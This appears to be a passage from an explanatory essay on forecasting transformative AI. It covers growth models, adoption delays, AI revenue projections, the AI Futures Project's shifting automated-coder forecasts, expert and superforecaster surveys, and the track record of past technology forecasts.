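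The 2026 models account for ideas becoming harder to find, and Tadepalli's includes one kind of bottleneck. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings, like the Epoch index, use a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But none of these models can show that the measured relationships will hold far beyond the data, the assumption that Thorstad rejects.

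Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which an acceleration could end early. AI might improve only one of two processes that training requires, and the other would then limit progress. Or a component might be near its ceiling. For example, software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can only double its performance. They call an acceleration that ends early a "growth spurt". Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

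A short spurt might still produce AI that can do most human work, which is enough for Davidson's argument, though it would not produce the godlike machines that Thorstad has in mind.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Acceleration might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become extremely good at optimising code while improving slowly at tasks with little training data or no quick way to check results.

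Even broad capabilities have no effect until people use them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did when factories replaced steam power with electricity. Owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

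Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Believers can reply that AI companies use their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research. Davidson adds that companies and governments would have huge incentives to remove obstacles, and that one country doing so would be enough. Unlike electric motors, AI that can do a manager's or an engineer's job could also help reorganise a company. But it can't by itself make regulators approve a product or persuade customers to trust it.

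Slow adoption would delay a transformation but not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, and Gordon thinks electricity helped change nearly every part of life. The industrial revolution took many decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore mainly about how suddenly the world will change and whether people will have time to adapt.

### What AI revenue shows

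Revenue is the best quick evidence against slow adoption, because customers pay for AI only if they use it or expect to. Schubert relies on revenue growth when he puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, citing one unnamed source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

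If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from $65 billion, it would reach $650 billion after one year, $6.5 trillion after two and $65 trillion after three, which is around half of world output. A few months later it would exceed all of world output. (Revenue and output aren't strictly comparable, since output excludes what companies spend on supplies from each other, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) The growth rate must therefore fall, whether or not AI transforms the economy.

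Anthropic's revenue growth may have slowed already. In a May comment on Schubert's essay, JoshYou wrote that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, an annual pace of about 80-fold, and cited a report that revenue was approaching $45 billion. Growth from $45 billion to $65 billion in about twelve weeks is an annual pace of roughly fivefold. The calculation is rough because both figures come from press reports, but it fits JoshYou's prediction that growth would slow within a few months.

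Projected revenue depends heavily on how much growth slows. JoshYou quotes an analysis of fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubled. The next table applies that pattern to Anthropic and also shows two constant growth rates. Threefold growth has roughly been typical for AI companies recently, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

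| Growth after July 2026 | Annual revenue in July 2029 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | $65 trillion |
| Threefold every year | $1.8 trillion |
| Tenfold at first, with the rate falling by a third per doubling | about $1 trillion |
| Tenfold at first, with the rate falling by half per doubling | about $0.5 trillion |

JoshYou puts the yearly revenue of the companies that led the internet and smartphone industries at around $1 trillion. The bottom two rows are therefore compatible with AI being another technology of that size, while the top row would require it to take over much of the world economy. All four rows start from the same $65 billion, so we can't use that figure to determine which path revenue will take. JoshYou's view that AI will become much bigger than the internet is a forecast of where growth will level off.

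The level of revenue wouldn't settle premise 3 either. When revenue rises because customers stop paying for something else, such as other software or human workers, it overstates how much more the economy produces. Revenue can also level off while people use far more AI, because prices are falling so fast. If the price of a task falls fourfold in a year and customers buy four times as many, revenue doesn't change.

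## What forecasters predict, and how earlier forecasts came out

How much AI revenue grows depends on what AI will be able to do, and a few people try to forecast that in detail. Many of them start from a measured trend and then have to judge how far it must continue before the world changes. Most of the disagreement is about that judgment.

### A forecast built from a trend

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its forecasts come from a mathematical model. The first milestone in the model is an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The version published in December 2025 works roughly like this:

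1. Take the measured time horizon of the best AI.
2. Estimate how quickly the horizon doubles, and whether later doublings will come faster.
3. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need.
4. Adjust the pace for slower growth in computing power and for the help that AI gives to AI research.

The model measures doublings in effective compute, but this example uses months because they are easier to follow. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of two hours, and the next doubling will take four and a quarter months. The table shows how long we would wait for an automated coder, not yet including the adjustment in step 4.

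| Each doubling, compared with the last | Required horizon: one working year | Required horizon: three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 5.6 years | 7.1 years |
| The same length | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 10% shorter | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

The forecast date depends more on the shape of the curve than on the required horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into three and a half years, so even an absurdly high requirement would delay the result by little more than a year. This is hyperbolic growth again, and data on past horizons hardly constrain how sharply the curve bends.

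Critics have focused on this choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, which makes it easier to check, though it can still be wrong about whatever it leaves out.

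### Four forecasts in a year

The forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025 the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an automated coder in late 2029. He said progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The new model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. The group had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo had lowered the required horizon from three years to one. In the example above, with doublings of constant length, these changes cut the wait from 5.3 years to 3.5. The lower requirement, which nobody can measure, accounts for about a third of that reduction.

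By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

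months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The present uplift is hard to estimate. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and that figure extends the wait to 44 months, until spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April. By October, The Indian Express reports, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, and estimated the company's overall speed-up at about twofold.

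The August model also has a version based on revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he chose the inputs for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

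The forecasters ran the same model with their own inputs, then used their judgement to adjust the output. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
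| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He did the same with the group's earlier model, moving its date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he still thought 2030 looked closer to right.

Three months later METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress at the company was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

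One of their methods, which kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. But these runs were at the extreme end of the model's results, and the model had just failed for reasons the team couldn't establish. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of the earliest is a simplified version of the old model, and most of the extrapolations rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic.

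Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research at Anthropic has accelerated, but argues that METR's report doesn't cover whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that it would, because progress in other fields needs data from outside the laboratory. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration shift the dates a great deal.

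Several other prominent forecasters also moved their predicted dates earlier that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small group, most of whom still expect the extreme dangers to be years away rather than months. Since they were largely reacting to one heavily redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

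### Can anyone extrapolate "impressiveness"?

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky doubted that transformative AI could be forecast from trends in how impressive AI systems are. He knew of no measure of impressiveness that experts wouldn't fiercely dispute, and he often saw one researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. AI also gains abilities in an odd order, since computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. He compared the problem to judging how close an eight-year-old is to being able to run a business without knowing how people grow up.

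Karnofsky preferred to forecast from underlying causes, such as the computing power used to train AI. He compared this to predicting when water will boil. At 150°F it shows no bubbles, but anyone who knows that it is getting hotter and boils at 212°F can estimate when they will appear. The method requires a known threshold, and nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

Karnofsky also considered the possibility that AI would first do whatever people can do in one second, then whatever they can do in ten seconds, and so on. This is close to what METR later measured. He expected even this orderly progression to be confusing, and the dispute about what horizon an automated coder needs suggests he was right. METR has supplied the measure he said was missing, at least for software, but it hasn't found the level at which AI becomes transformative.

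### Multiplying the steps

Another way to forecast is to list every step that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps in the list have succeeded.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
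| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't delay it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
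| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The table shows which steps someone who expects a transformative future would have to dispute. The step about running costs lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that AI would need about as much computation as the brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They also guessed that chips were around 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years.

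"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Small errors also compound. Raising each probability by a fifth, capped at 100%, increases the estimate from 0.4% to 1.9%.

A deeper problem is that the steps may succeed or fail together. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is nearly 30%, because success at the first step is strong evidence that advanced AI is easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this error and say they avoided it, for example by assuming that chip factories would be built much faster in a world on the way to AGI. But it is very hard to imagine nine earlier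 successes vividly enough before judging the tenth.

The method also fails if the list includes a step that isn't necessary. AI that can't use robots could still transform research and office work, although it wouldn't meet the 2043 forecast's definition. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One failure doesn't discredit the method, and the 2043 forecast still has 17 years to run.

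### Asking many people

Surveys avoid dependence on one person's model. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of several hundred experts on AI, economics and policy, along with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

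AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, assuming that science continued without major disruption. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Anyone can make a prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and update it at any time. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few specific tests, and October 2032 for a more demanding version.

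Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 FRI exercise in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on a set of questions for four months, first alone and then in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so on such questions FRI rewarded participants partly for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

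At the time, Metaculus had one question with an easier standard than FRI's and another with a harder one. Metaculus forecasters predicted 2028 for the easier standard and 2040 for the harder one, both earlier than the superforecasters' date for FRI's standard. The choice of forecasters therefore changed the predicted date by at least twenty years.

These dates don't show what AGI would do to the economy. The economists FRI surveyed expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress in which AI could do nearly all physical tasks by 2030. Under the same assumption, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with 61% now. Schubert calls this a slight fall, but a commenter on his essay notes that the American figure has stayed between 58% and 67% since records began in the 1940s. The economists thus expected a smaller share of adults in the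 labour force than at any time in those records, but an economy growing only a little faster than usual. This survey is more relevant to premise 3 (that a continued speed-up would transform the world) than any date for AGI, although economists have no more experience of such an economy than anyone else.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every *task*, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. Karnofsky reports medians of about 2061 and 2138. These answers are 77 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. Respondents put the automation of AI research at about 2104, four decades after the median date for every task. In the 2023 survey the gap between tasks and occupations was still 69 years.

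Superforecasters also make inconsistent forecasts. After FRI's 2022 tournament, their median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the later deadline includes every year before the earlier one. They also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, although the tournament forecast for "advanced AI" was 2060. To meet that milestone, AI had to hold a convincing two-hour conversation, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly master an old video game. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AI could do all of this and still be far from replacing workers.

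The format of a question can affect the answer even more. Replying to Schubert, Bouchard mentions a survey in which posing the question differently changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. Karnofsky concluded from the 2016 results that researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard". If so, a median of 2047 or 2050 shows that many informed people take AGI this century seriously, but a ten-year difference between surveys means very little.

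### Forecasts that were too slow

Several short-term forecasts of AI test scores have proved much too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a prize competition to forecast scores for June 2022. According to his *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image recognition would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

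Extending a trend line would have predicted MATH scores no better. The researchers who created the test warned in 2021 that, if trends continued, it would be impractical to get strong results just by building larger models. Progress came faster partly because Google trained a model specially on mathematical text and had it work through problems step by step. As Second Thoughts points out, someone who plotted speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

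In FRI's forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI's review of the tournament found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, although both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. FRI has since said that its current panel also seems to be substantially underestimating AI.

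People who follow AI full time have made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected time horizons on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long. Horizons on AI companies' everyday internal tasks were shorter than on METR's, so this result doesn't show that AI exceeded expectations by as much in general.

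### Forecasts that were too fast

The most famous failed predictions come from the early years of AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Luke Muehlhauser's *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but finds that later writers have exaggerated it. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, answers about when human-level AI would arrive were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

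Simon and Newell had seen programs prove theorems and play games after a few years' work, and they judged how much remained to be done by how impressive these results seemed. They had no measured trend to extend, so their record supports Karnofsky's warning about impressions more than it counts against extrapolation.

Forecasters who did use trends have also expected progress too soon, though they missed by much less. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. But Greenblatt's later forecast for 2026 was too slow.

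*AI 2027* has been graded several times. *Checking in on AI-2027* put reality about one month behind the scenario in September 2025, but the predictions it checked were only a few months old. In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team found that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a two-year forecast comes true eight months late, which is a small error by the standards of this field. Some other predictions were wrong, including that of a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects. In November the team calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results could be right, because the August grade combined many measures and the November one used only one.

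Metaculus's forecast date for the demanding version of AGI fell from 2040 in October 2022 to 2031 in December 2024, a figure Benjamin Todd gives in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). By July 2026 it had moved back to late 2032. In both December 2024 and July 2026, the forecast put AGI a little over six years away.

### Why people underestimate compounding

Psychologists partly explain forecasts that are too slow by people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked for its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In tasks like this, two thirds of people commonly gave less than a tenth of the right number. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday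 experience with growing quantities helped.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same exponential growth bias among Americans in March 2020, who tended to think that coronavirus cases were rising in a straight line. In their experiments, correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

The bias can explain how someone might accept that time horizons double every four months and still be astonished when they are 64 times as long two years later. People can avoid it by doing the calculation. Wagenaar and Sagaria designed their series to be exponential, but in real life a low guess may also reflect a sensible suspicion that growth will slow, so forecasting less than the trend isn't necessarily a mistake. The bias also can't explain the errors about MATH, because those forecasters had charts and time to think, and nothing in the past scores suggested what was coming.

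### Trend lines against expert judgement

Trend extrapolation has a better record than expert judgment at forecasting the cost of established technologies. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared earlier expert forecasts of energy costs in 2019 with what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models' ranges contained the true cost far more often than the experts' did. Nearly all forecasts from both sources underestimated progress.

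*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) covers a wider range of technologies. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. But a higher share of the events that experts predicted had happened. The researchers concluded that expert judgment is better for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so technology does not generally arrive sooner than people think.

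AI forecasts can be compared with outcomes over only a few years. Since 2021, experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. METR's original trend line also underestimated progress, but it correctly predicted that time horizons would grow several-fold within a year. That is a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting AI's performance on similar tasks a year or two ahead, and to expect errors in both directions.

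The record is much less useful for predicting when AGI or a transformed economy will arrive. These forecasts cover decades, and hardly any that used a measured AI trend have reached their predicted dates. They also require a threshold, such as the time horizon an automated coder needs, which can't be derived from a trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland know the same data and have built the same model, yet in August 2026 the dates by which they were 90% sure an automated coder would exist were forty years apart.
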